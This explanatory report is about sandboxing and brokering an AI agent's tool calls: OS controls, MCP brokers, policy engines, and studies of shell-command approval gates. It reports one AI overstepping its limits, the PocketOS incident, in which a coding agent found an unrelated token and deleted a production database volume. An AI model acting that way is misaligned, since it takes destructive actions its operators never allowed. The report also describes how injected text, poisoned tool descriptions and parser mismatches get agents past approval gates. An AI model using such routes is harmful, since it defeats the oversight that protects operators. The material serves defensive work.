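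Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses, so they can't allow one server on port 443 and block another. Landlock also can't yet restrict some file operations, including changes to permissions and ownership. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever the kernel supports. The same wrapper would then provide different protection on 40 hosts with different kernels, so the administrator should check the kernel versions.

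**seccomp** filters system calls. For each call, the filter receives the call's number and arguments, but it can't read memory that an argument points to. The type of a new network socket is a plain number, so a filter can refuse all internet sockets. A file's name is in memory, so the filter can't permit one file and refuse another. Without this limit, a program could change the name after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the kernel code that a program can reach, and other mechanisms have to control files and data.

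| Mechanism | Who sets it | What it checks | Example of what it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | Root | Account, host, target account, program, arguments | A restart the administrator wanted and one an attacker caused |
| AppArmor | Root | File paths, capabilities, network use | Different requests sent through one permitted socket |
| SELinux | Root | Labels on processes, files and other objects | Two files with the same label |
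| Landlock | The process itself | Directory trees, ports, capabilities, namespaces | Two servers on the same port |
| seccomp | The process itself | System call numbers and arguments | Two file names |

### Child processes

Suppose a colleague adds a fourth operation, `selftest`, which runs a script that starts a dozen other programs. The wrapper checks only the word `selftest` and never receives the commands inside the script. A filter on the agent's tool calls wouldn't receive them either. If an attacker can influence a file that the script reads, the wrapper's check gives no protection.

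The kernel's restrictions still apply because those programs must use system calls to open files or connections. A new process inherits its parent's Landlock rules and seccomp filters. Under AppArmor and SELinux, the policy determines which restrictions a new program gets. The administrator therefore has to predict which files and connections the whole group of processes needs, but not every command in the script.

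A process's restrictions pass to its children, but not to other processes that act on its requests. When `systemctl` sends a request to systemd to restart `shop`, the new process is a child of systemd and has none of the restrictions on `systemctl`. A sandboxed process with access to systemd's socket can therefore cause effects outside the sandbox, if its account has the right to request them. Landlock has been able to block connections to such sockets since version 9 of its interface, and the log operation probably doesn't need any.

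### A permitted restart at the wrong moment

None of these mechanisms checks the reason for an action. Suppose that during the busiest hour of the week, an attacker puts text in the access log that makes `shop` appear to have stopped responding, and the agent sends `restart`. The command passes the wrapper's exact-match check, the account, program and arguments match a sudo rule, and the kernel permits the system calls. The restart disconnects customers even though every check worked as intended.

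sudoers entries can have start and end dates, which suit a maintenance window but don't help with a restart that may be needed at any time. The `restart-shop` script can do better by testing facts that bear on the purpose. It could request a page from `shop` and refuse to restart a service that answers normally. This would stop the restart in the example, but it would also stop a legitimate restart after a configuration change, which would need another route. The script also has no information about the other 39 hosts, so it can't tell whether they are restarting at the same time.

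### NVIDIA's case for operating-system controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, argues that the operating system should enforce the main restrictions on agents. Its January 2026 guidance, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, covers coding agents on developers' machines. These agents write code and run it to see what happens. Software around the agent can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it loses control once the command starts another process. Attackers exploit this by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

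The team considers three controls mandatory:

- **Network egress**, meaning outgoing connections. The system should block connections except to known-good destinations, so that an attacker can't send data out or open a remote shell.
- **Writes outside the workspace**, the directory where the agent does its job. Some files elsewhere, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically later, outside the sandbox.
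- **Writes to configuration files**, even inside the workspace. These files can define commands that the agent's software runs by itself, often without a sandbox. Only a person editing the file directly should be able to change them.

The third control would have prevented the Amp attack, in which an agent edited its own settings file.

Strict controls interrupt people because an agent has to ask when it needs a new website or a file outside its workspace. NVIDIA warns that developers who get many such requests start to approve them without reading them. To reduce the number of requests, it recommends free access inside the workspace, an allowlist for known needs, and a person's approval for most other things. An organisation-wide denylist protects the most sensitive files, and no approval can override it. NVIDIA also rules out remembered approvals, so developers still have to answer some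 requests repeatedly.

The January guidance argues that operating-system restrictions should make command lists redundant, except as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured. A later post, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, recommends avoiding command-line tools. However, if an agent needs one, the post recommends a strict allowlist of commands as well as isolation and egress controls. It also explains that an allowlist can't be enough for a coding agent, because developers need commands that run tests or install packages, and these run whatever code the project or package contains.

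The later post draws on six months of tests against several agents. Egress controls forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still get some agents to reveal credentials in the chat, since blocking connections doesn't protect a secret that the agent can read and repeat. The post doesn't report how many agents the team tested or how often each attack worked, and one of the sandboxes it suggests is NVIDIA's own product. It is better evidence that these controls help than of how much each one helps.

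The `shop` agent still benefits from a command list, because no rule about files or connections could allow a restart of `shop` but refuse a restart of another service. The list can be short and exact, since the agent doesn't need to run code of its own. The three controls are useful too. On the agent's machine, the administrator can permit connections only to the model and the broker, limit writes to one directory, and make root the owner of the agent's settings. On the 40 hosts, a firewall rule can refuse new outgoing connections from processes that run as `shopagent`, without affecting `shop`, which runs under its own account. These restrictions should cause little of the friction that NVIDIA describes, because a job with three fixed operations rarely needs an exception.

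## How a broker checks and carries out a tool call

The controls on web17 have no information about the other 39 hosts, or about which agent and person are behind a request. A broker can have both kinds of information, because every request for every host goes through it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents usually reach such a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP development kits a month, although automated builds probably account for many of those.

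An MCP server offers tools. The agent's software first sends the request `tools/list` and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The schema is a machine-readable definition of the arguments that the tool accepts. The software shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the software sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments:

```
{"name": "restart_service", "arguments": {"host": "web17"}}
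```

A broker can be an MCP server or a proxy in front of MCP servers that other people wrote. The `shop` broker is a server with its own tools.

MCP defines the messages and leaves most of the security to whoever builds the server. The NSA notes that authentication is optional and that many implementations omit it. Microsoft says in an April 2026 post about its Agent Governance Toolkit that the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before the call runs. An administrator who installs an MCP server therefore doesn't automatically have a broker in the sense used here.

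### One free-form tool or three typed operations

The administrator has to choose what the tools are. The simplest broker offers one tool, `run_command`, with a host and a command string as its arguments. The alternative is one tool for each typed operation. This is the definition of the log operation:

```
name:         show_log
description:  Show the last lines of the shop log on one host
inputSchema:
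  { "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "host":  {"enum": ["web1", "web2", ..., "web40"]},
      "lines": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500}
    },
    "required": ["host", "lines"],
    "additionalProperties": false }
```

The last line of the schema makes the broker refuse any argument that the definition doesn't name. The tools `show_status` and `restart_service` take only a host. Together the three schemas accept exactly the 20,080 requests on the administrator's list.

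Both designs let the broker check who is calling and which host the call names. They differ in the policies that an administrator can write about the effect of a call:

| Intended policy | With `run_command` | With typed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on the 40 hosts | Check `host`, and also whether the command connects to another machine | Check `host` |
| Show at most 500 log lines | Recognise every command that can print a log, and work out how much it prints | Check `lines` |
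| Allow two restarts in ten minutes | Recognise every command that can restart `shop` | Count calls to `restart_service` |
| Ask a person about further restarts | As above, or ask about every command | Ask about calls to `restart_service` that exceed the limit |

A broker that accepts command strings can search them for signs of danger. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns, which cover threats such as shell injection and access to sensitive files. The system blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it also blocked six of 500 harmless calls. Those six were ordinary database queries that resembled an attack.

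The 48 attacks came from published techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants. Denylists usually have this weakness, and it gets worse when a filter and a shell interpret the same string differently. The `restart_service` tool needs no patterns because its only argument is one of 40 host names.

Typed operations take more work to maintain, since somebody has to write a new one whenever the agent's job grows. A short list of operations may never be enough for an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults. The `shop` agent's job is fixed, so the administrator only has to write its operations once.

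### Before the command runs

**Identity.** The agent's software sends a token with each request. The token is usually a record, signed by an identity service, that names the agent and any person it is working for. The broker checks the signature and the expiry date. The draft authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol also require a server to reject any token that was not issued for it.

The broker must check who is asking because several people may use the same agent. If a support worker who may only view `shop` asks the agent to restart it, the broker should refuse, even though the agent may restart `shop` for an administrator. The broker must take the names from the token, because anything in the arguments may come from an attacker.

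The broker's tool list includes only the tools that this agent and this person may use. The support worker's agent gets `show_status` and `show_log`, so the model isn't shown the restart tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, explicitly allows the list to depend on the caller's authorization but forbids it from changing as a side effect of the caller's other requests.

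To withdraw the restart tool after the agent has read a log, for example, a broker has to refuse the call when the agent makes it. The broker needs a second check at that point anyway, because the agent's software may be using an old copy of the tool list, and an injected instruction can name a tool that was never on the list.

**Arguments.** The broker checks the arguments against the schema. If the agent asks for 5,000 log lines and the schema allows fewer, the broker refuses the call and returns an error that explains the limit, which the model can use to correct its request. MCP distinguishes such errors from protocol errors, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. Calling an unknown tool, for example, causes a protocol error.

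**Policy.** A valid request may still be unwelcome. Many brokers leave this decision to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. In Cedar, one of the common policy languages, the `shop` rules could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"shop-agent",
    action in [Action::"show_status", Action::"show_log"],
    resource in HostGroup::"shop"
);

permit (
    principal == Agent::"shop-agent",
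    action == Action::"restart_service",
    resource in HostGroup::"shop"
) when { context.restarts_last_10_min < 2 };
```

Cedar refuses every request that no `permit` rule matches. It doesn't store earlier requests, so the broker has to count the restarts and supply the number. If a bug makes the broker leave the number out, Cedar can't evaluate the second rule, so it ignores that rule and refuses the restart. If an administrator instead wrote the limit as a separate `forbid` rule beside an unconditional `permit`, the same bug would make Cedar ignore the `forbid` rule and allow every restart.

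The broker must also process restart requests one at a time. Otherwise, if 40 requests arrive together, it could read a count of zero for each and allow them all. With a correct count, an attacker who steers the agent needs more than three hours to restart all 40 hosts, instead of the minute taken by the attack described earlier. The attacker could still use up the allowance just before a restart is needed, so there should be a way to get an exception.

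**A person's approval.** The broker can hold a third restart and ask the administrator on duty to approve it. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but its advice on confirmation prompts is for the agent's own software, which would put the approval check on the agent's machine. MCP also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more input, which the agent's software supplies when it repeats the call. This would be a poor way to collect an approval, because a compromised agent could supply the approval itself. The broker should contact the administrator directly, through a channel that the agent can't write to.

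The approval should cover one exact request. If the administrator approves a restart of web17, the agent must not be able to switch the request to another host or use the approval twice. The request should also expire. In AEGIS, the agent stops completely while it waits up to five minutes for approval.

### Running the command and returning the output

The broker adds the host credential only after a request passes every check. For a restart on web17, it opens an SSH connection with its own key and sends the single word `restart`, which the forced command on the host accepts.

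Like the wrapper, the broker has to build the command from the checked fields without creating shell text. The NSA reports that some open-source MCP servers passed tool parameters on for execution without cleaning them, which let attackers run arbitrary commands.

If the connection breaks just after the broker sends `restart`, the broker can't tell whether the service restarted. Repeating a restart disconnects customers again, and the NSA notes that MCP itself doesn't ensure that a repeated operation has no further effect. The broker should therefore request the service's status, which is harmless to repeat, before it tries `restart_service` again.

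The output then goes back through the broker, which can limit its length and remove passwords or other secrets. The broker can't make the log safe to read, because the agent needs the lines that visitors to the website can influence. The status operation is easier to make safe, because the broker can read the output of `systemctl` itself and return only the host's name and one of a few fixed words, such as `active` or `failed`. MCP supports this through an output schema, but tools rarely have one. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, cite a count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers had an output schema.

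Finally, the broker logs the agent, the person, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the result. It should log the decision before it contacts the host, so that a crash during the call still leaves a record. It should also log refusals, since several in a row may be the first sign of an injection.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in a proxy

This work would be unnecessary if models reliably obeyed instructions to use only certain tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested whether three fairly small models do so: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

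Uppala collected 507 tools from services such as Stripe and GitHub and sorted them by purpose, such as payments or analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent with one role to use a tool that belonged to another. Some asked for the forbidden action directly, and others only implied it. In a third group, the requester claimed special authority, such as a supposed finance chief demanding a refund from an analytics agent. The last group began with a harmless request and moved on to the forbidden one. Each model had to choose one tool from a set of 71 to 182.

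The study compared three conditions. In the first, the model received all the tools and no guidance. In the second, a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Proxy |
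|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros were certain before the experiment began, since a model can't pick a tool from a list that doesn't include it. They confirm that the design works as intended but don't measure how well the proxy resists an attack. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. Uppala doesn't report any attacks on that second check.

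The main finding is in the middle column, but it comes with some reservations. The models had to choose a tool every time, so none could refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the rules only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases. The two tests used different requests, but the forced choice probably explains part of Haiku's 11.5%. The study also used a single prompt template, and larger or newer models may do better.

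Even so, an administrator cannot know in advance how often a given model will obey. Microsoft got a similar result in an internal test, where attacks on an agent with only prompt rules led to violations in 26.67% of cases.

In the separate test, Llama still called some tool in 71% of the cases where no permitted tool could do the job, even with the forbidden tools hidden. Filtering therefore keeps the `restart_service` tool from the support worker's agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from calling another tool that can't do the job.

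Uppala names three attacks that the proxy doesn't cover:

- **A stolen signing key.** Someone with the key that signs the tokens can create a valid token for any role.
- **A poisoned registry.** The proxy trusts its list of tools. An attacker who controls one of the MCP servers behind it can put hidden instructions in a tool's description, which the model then reads.
- **Delegation.** An agent without permission for an action may ask a second agent that has it. The proxy sees a valid request from the second agent.

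The `shop` broker is less exposed to a poisoned registry because its administrator wrote all three tools. A broker that combines other people's servers has to review every change to a tool's description. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

### Checking the response as well as the request

Uppala's proxy decides which tools an agent may use. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda published a more detailed design in August 2026. Their "trusted tool boundary" translates every call into a typed operation on a particular resource and can change both the request and the response.

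The owner of the data sets the maximum that any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it. A developer who configures an agent badly can therefore make it less useful, but can't give it more access than the owner allowed. The broker permits, refuses or holds each request. It can also narrow a permitted request, for example by lowering the number of records, and remove fields from the answer before the model reads them.

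Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. They gave 71 tasks to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, every agent had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and half the runs also had the boundary. Other runs left out the rules. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

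The share of runs that failed was 57.6% with prompt rules alone and 0.2% with the boundary. Because some scenarios had many more tasks than others, the main analysis weighted each scenario equally. This gave a smaller reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

Most of these failures involved data that the agent read. Forbidden changes, which are more like an unwanted restart, fell from 5.5% to zero. The benefit for an agent that looks after `shop` is probably closer to the drop in forbidden changes, because the main risk is its actions rather than the data it reads.

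The prompt rules cut the share of answers that contained a protected value to 3.7%, from 27.5% for agents without such rules. But protected data, which the agents should never have received, still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

The boundary also reduced the share of completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, since the policy refused or held the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks. The test set focuses on cases where the policy should intervene, so it can't measure how often a broker would interfere with ordinary work.

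The design comes from Redpanda's own product, and the experiment left out some of the parts that matter most for server administration. The released version can hold a request but can't resume it after a person approves it. The tests also assume that nobody has taken over the boundary and that no other route leads to the data.

### The case for the broker

A broker can apply rules that no single host could enforce, such as the limit of two restarts across all 40 hosts. It can distinguish a support worker's request from an administrator's. When the rules change, the administrator edits one policy instead of 40 configurations. The agent never holds a host key, so the broker can cut off its access at once by refusing its token.

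In principle, the broker can also check a request against the task and what the agent did earlier. It can use the task only if a trustworthy source supplies it, such as a ticket that a person opened. It has the sequence of calls but may not use it. Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, checks each call separately and can't yet detect a harmful series of permitted calls.

Millstone and colleagues observed a small case of this problem. Their boundary hid email addresses from an agent, but the agent could filter records by address and see how many matched. It learned parts of the hidden addresses from a few such queries, although each query was allowed. The restart limit works because the administrator anticipated that sequence.

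Guidance from September 2026 by the cloud provider AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also puts the main control at the tool call. It describes default denial at tool invocation as the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. A policy engine evaluates each call and refuses whatever the rules don't permit. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the system is, and low-impact actions can run unattended. If an agent exceeds a set threshold, it is suspended automatically, without human confirmation.

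The reason for this advice is that the check works the same way whether or not an injection has succeeded. Uppala's results support that argument, but the reported guidance has no experiment of its own. "Default denial" also protects less than it seems to if the one permitted tool is `run_command`, because the policy engine can't list that tool's effects.

### Routes that avoid the broker

These benefits depend on the agent having no other way to reach the hosts. An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, shows how easily an agent can find another way. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

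PocketOS kept its production database with Railway, a hosting company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays Crane's account that the agent was doing a routine task when a credential didn't match, and that it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. According to Crane, the agent searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one that someone had stored in an unrelated file to manage domain names, and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

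Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. It doesn't name the customer, but Tom's Hardware links the post to PocketOS. Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that the agent used it to call Railway's API directly. Someone who deleted the same volume through the website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

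Neither account mentions a prompt injection. The agent seems to have chosen the deletion by itself, so an agent may avoid a broker even when nobody is attacking it.

Railway also runs an MCP server with a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that these tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is true at most for an agent with no other access. The agent at PocketOS needed only the token it had on disk and its ability to send web requests.

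For `shop`, the equivalent is the old SSH key mentioned earlier, which still gives access to one of the hosts. The broker can't refuse, count or log a restart that the agent sends with that key. AEGIS has the same gap, since it doesn't cover calls made outside the agent software it monitors. The administrator has to close such routes on the agent's machine, the network and the hosts.

Railway's fix was to delay all deletions by 48 hours, including those made through its API. The delay protects the data from an agent with a stray token as well as from one that uses the approved tools, because it is built into the service that carries out the deletion.

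### The broker as a target

A broker concentrates access that was previously spread out. An attacker who steers the `shop` agent can request three operations, but one who takes over the broker gets its keys for all 40 hosts and can change the policy and the log. The broker is also exposed to hostile text, since it processes arguments from the agent and output from the hosts.

Uppala did not test this case, and neither did Millstone and colleagues, who explicitly exclude a compromised proxy from their claims. The case is realistic, since OpenAI's July 2026 incident included the compromise of a proxy that its agents were permitted to use.

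What an intruder gains depends on the broker's keys. If the broker logs in to each host as root, the intruder controls the whole service. If its keys permit only the forced commands, the intruder can send the same 20,080 requests as the agent, but without the limit on restarts or the need for approval.

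## When a filter and a shell read the same command differently

An approval gate that checks commands as text splits the string into commands and arguments and compares them with its rules. If the rules permit the command, the gate usually passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again in its own way. When the two interpretations differ, the host runs something the gate did not approve.

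The two can differ over something as small as a quotation mark. Suppose an agent searches a log file for a phrase:

```
grep "connection reset" shop.log
```

A shell removes the quotation marks and runs `grep` with two arguments, the phrase and the file name. A crude gate that splits the string at every space gets three arguments, two of them with a stray quotation mark. The difference is harmless here, but an attacker who can choose the string can look for one where the difference hides a forbidden command from the gate.

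A better parser narrows the difference but can't easily remove it. Shell syntax has many rarely used features, and the meaning of some strings depends on the host's files and variables when they run, so a gate that has only the text can't determine their final arguments. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, Joshi (2026) proposes running a command without a person's approval only if the software interprets it exactly as the shell will. Joshi's own program, Crewroom, doesn't yet meet that rule.

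Many failures of this kind are publicly documented. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands in coding agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for 113 of them. The other 58 concern ten better-known products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI. The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for faults and how readily a project publishes them, so these figures don't show which agent is safest.

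### Three gaps between approval and effect

Li's study separates three ways in which an approved command can have a forbidden effect.

One string can contain several commands. If a gate's parser misses the boundary between two of them, it treats the second as an argument of the first. The gate then does not check the second as a command, so even an explicit rule against it has no effect.

A gate can also parse a command exactly as the shell does and still approve something harmful, because it doesn't account for what the arguments make a permitted program do. Many programs that people use only for reading have options that write a file or start another program, and a rule that permits such a program by name permits all of these options. Setting environment variables in front of the command or redirecting its output can have similar effects.

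Finally, some software runs a command with fewer restrictions once a rule has approved it. A mistaken approval then also removes the protection that should have limited the damage.

A better parser helps only when the gate mistakes where one command ends and the next begins. It does not prevent a program from writing files through permitted options, or the software from turning off a sandbox.

### Comparing a checker's verdict with what happens

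ParseGap is a testing system for the part of an approval gate that judges commands, which Li calls the checker. For each command string, it works as follows:

1. The vendor's own checker, without modifications, receives the string and a policy. It answers allow, ask or refuse.
2. GNU Bash 5.2 runs the same string in an isolated container with no network.
3. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting change to the files they watch.
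4. If the policy forbids any of these effects and the checker answered allow, ParseGap records a violation.

Li discarded strings that had no forbidden effect when Bash ran them. Otherwise, the checker would have been credited for refusing attacks that don't work and penalised for allowing them. The remaining 4,174 attack cases fell into six groups, including replays of published advisories and automatically generated variations.

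The main policy permitted only reading, through 18 inspection programs, six read-only git subcommands, and limited use of two other tools. The threat model assumes the attacker controls the text the agent reads and the files in the project directory. Li excluded attacks that only read secrets or stop a service from working, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do with the approved commands.

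The study covers eight coding agents in their versions of November 2026. All eight pass approved text to a system shell. The table shows two of the six groups of attacks, and how many of 161 harmless read-only commands each checker declined to approve by itself:

| Checker | Syntax attacks allowed (of 405) | Argument attacks allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands not approved (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
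| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 4 |
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 28 |
| Codex CLI | 3.0% | 39 | 37 |

Cline's zero in the last column cannot be compared with the other figures because Li had to use a broader check that also approved 219 of 316 commands that were not read-only.

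Five of the checkers allowed at most 4% of the attacks that used unusual syntax. But three of those five, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Codex CLI, allowed 39 to 41 of the 55 argument attacks. These attacks use only programs on the allowlist, and the checker and Bash parse every word in them the same way. In 18 of the 55, the allowlisted program starts another program.

Mistral Vibe did better because its developers had written special checks for 15 programs and for file paths outside the project. It still allowed 20 argument attacks, seven of which started another program. Continue allowed the fewest, nine, but it also declined to approve 18 of the harmless commands. Codex CLI declined to approve more harmless commands than any other checker and still allowed 39 attacks, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists from public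 projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block the operations they were meant to prevent.

### Seventeen root causes

Li traced the failures to 17 separate causes, counting variants of the same fault once:

- Seven are differences between a checker's parser and Bash.
- Five involve arguments, environment variables or redirected output.
- One is a mistake in the order in which a checker applies its rules.
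- Two concern confinement or the classification of dangerous commands.
- Two are default settings that let an agent run commands without approval when no person is present.

The last two are documented choices, so Li reports them separately from the 15 defects.

One of the parser faults is in tree-sitter-bash, a library that several agents use to analyse shell commands. The fault hides a second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, so even Gemini's high-priority rules against that command miss it. Developers who use an established parser avoid many mistakes of their own but inherit its faults, so one fault can affect several products.

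The rule-order mistake is in Qwen Code. Its checker correctly detects that one command contains another and sets the decision to "ask", which would prompt the user. A later step then finds a rule that allows the outer command and changes the decision to "allow", so the user isn't prompted.

Li notified the vendors and the library's maintainers on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days, until about 20 February 2027, before publishing full details. The preprint therefore leaves out the exact inputs for faults that are still open, so outside researchers can't yet reproduce all the results. Roo Code and Continue had already stopped development, so fixes for these two seem unlikely. The study is recent, has a single author, and excludes closed-source products whose terms forbid automated testing.

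### An allow rule that switched off the sandbox

Codex CLI can run commands in a read-only sandbox, which uses Landlock and another Linux isolation tool. Li ran the 55 argument attacks inside this sandbox without any allow rules. None made a lasting change to a file. The kernel refused the writes, so the sandbox did not need to detect the dangerous arguments.

Li then added allow rules for the inspection programs and kept the read-only setting. Codex CLI runs a string without the sandbox when every command in it matches an allow rule, so this change exposed 39 of the 55 cases. A user might add such rules only to avoid repeated questions about harmless commands, and would have no obvious reason to expect the rules to turn off the read-only protection too.

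The figure of 39 comes from combining the checker's verdicts with Codex's rule for switching off the sandbox. Li confirmed the behaviour in ten live trials, five with each of two models. No sandbox process started in any trial, and all ten attacks succeeded.

This result supports NVIDIA's argument that the operating system should enforce the main restrictions, but only if the agent's software can't relax them after approving a command. On the `shop` hosts, the firewall and file permissions apply whatever the wrapper decides. The exception is sudo, which gives a command root's rights by approving it. This is another reason to write every argument into the sudo rule.

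### Trials with live models

A fault in a checker matters less if models rarely produce the commands that exploit it. Li therefore tested the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 56 initial control trials, the agents ran harmless commands and blocked forbidden ones, which confirmed that the restrictions were active.

In the main trials, seven of the agents had rules that should have prevented the forbidden effect. Li directly prompted the model to run the attack command. The effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All seven agents failed at least once with each model.

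The gates explain little of the difference between the models. Only Qwen Code blocked an attack command in its original form, once with each model. In six of DeepSeek's eight other unsuccessful trials, the model made no tool call. In the other two, it put the command inside another one, and Mistral Vibe asked for approval of the combined command.

Continue wasn't among the seven because Li ran the complete agent only in its default unattended mode, which permits shell commands. Its trials belong to another set, with 13 trials per model, in modes where the default settings permit the effect. Across the two sets, all 16 combinations of agent and model produced forbidden effects, 14 of them under configured rules.

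Because Li asked for the commands directly, these trials show that the faults work in complete products, but not how often an injection would succeed. A smaller set of trials is closer to a real attack. Li put the instructions in a README, the file that introduces a software project, and tested OpenCode and Roo Code:

| Agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
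| Roo Code | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Nine trials per model are too few to estimate a success rate, but they confirm that text in an ordinary file can lead a model to send a command that the gate wrongly approves. They also suggest that a cautious model can reduce the risk, although an administrator can't rely on that in the worst case, where the attacker chooses the tool call.

### ShellPlan: interpret once and run the result

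Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, is a gate that interprets the string itself and then runs its own interpretation, so no shell receives the text. For the log search at the start of this section, it would work like this:

1. **Compile.** ShellPlan translates the string into a plan. Here the plan has one command, the program `grep` with the arguments `connection reset` and `shop.log`. A longer string can produce several connected commands. ShellPlan understands only a strict subset of Bash and refers anything else to a person.
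2. **Check.** It compares each command in the plan with the policy, including commands nested inside others. The program must be on the allowlist, and its arguments must fit a positive specification, which lists the options the program may have and how many file names it may take. ShellPlan refers an unlisted option to a person even if nobody has ever found a way to misuse it.
3. **Expand and check again.** It replaces any variables and file-name patterns with their values, then repeats the check on the final arguments. A variable that looked harmless in the text may turn out to contain a forbidden option.
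4. **Run.** It passes the argument vector directly to the kernel, as the `shop` wrapper does. If the plan redirects output to a file, ShellPlan opens the file itself and checks again at that moment that the path leads where it did before.

ShellPlan never changes the sandbox, so its approval can't remove the host's other restrictions.

The second step is essential. An earlier version of ShellPlan without argument specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 argument attacks, even though no shell interpreted the string again. The final version has specifications for 20 common utilities. Programs such as git need additional checks because a project's configuration can name other programs for git to run, so ShellPlan examines that configuration before it starts git.

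Li proves that ShellPlan starts only the commands in the approved plan, apart from a fixed set of harmless checks, and never passes any part of the original string to a shell. Li also proves a limit on which files and programs a plan can affect, assuming that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of this assumption on 1,213 options and found no remaining mismatches in whether an option takes a value, after finding nine in an earlier round.

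The proofs barely cover programs that run other people's code. In one experiment on recorded coding sessions, Li's policy permitted a program that runs a project's tests. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted, 44 had effects outside the read-only policy, and that program caused all of them. This is consistent with NVIDIA's warning that command lists can't be enough for coding agents.

ShellPlan is also complicated enough to have faults of its own. Two rounds of review found 14 security faults, which Li fixed before the main evaluation. A third round found one more case, in which a specially prepared directory allowed writes to git's own files. In another case, ShellPlan's output differed from Bash's, with no effect on security. Other researchers will probably find more faults once they can examine the code, which Li plans to publish after the disclosure period.

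### The price of a stricter gate

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack cases. To find out whether agents could still do useful work, Li gave ten models 19 tasks each under four conditions. Nine tasks contained attacks and ten were benign, which gives 90 attack runs and 100 benign runs for each condition:

| Gate | Successful attacks (of 90) | Benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median gate time per task |
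|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 87 | about 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

Roo Code's checker reduced the attacks only from 62 to 56 and caused nine benign tasks to fail. ShellPlan stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by 19.

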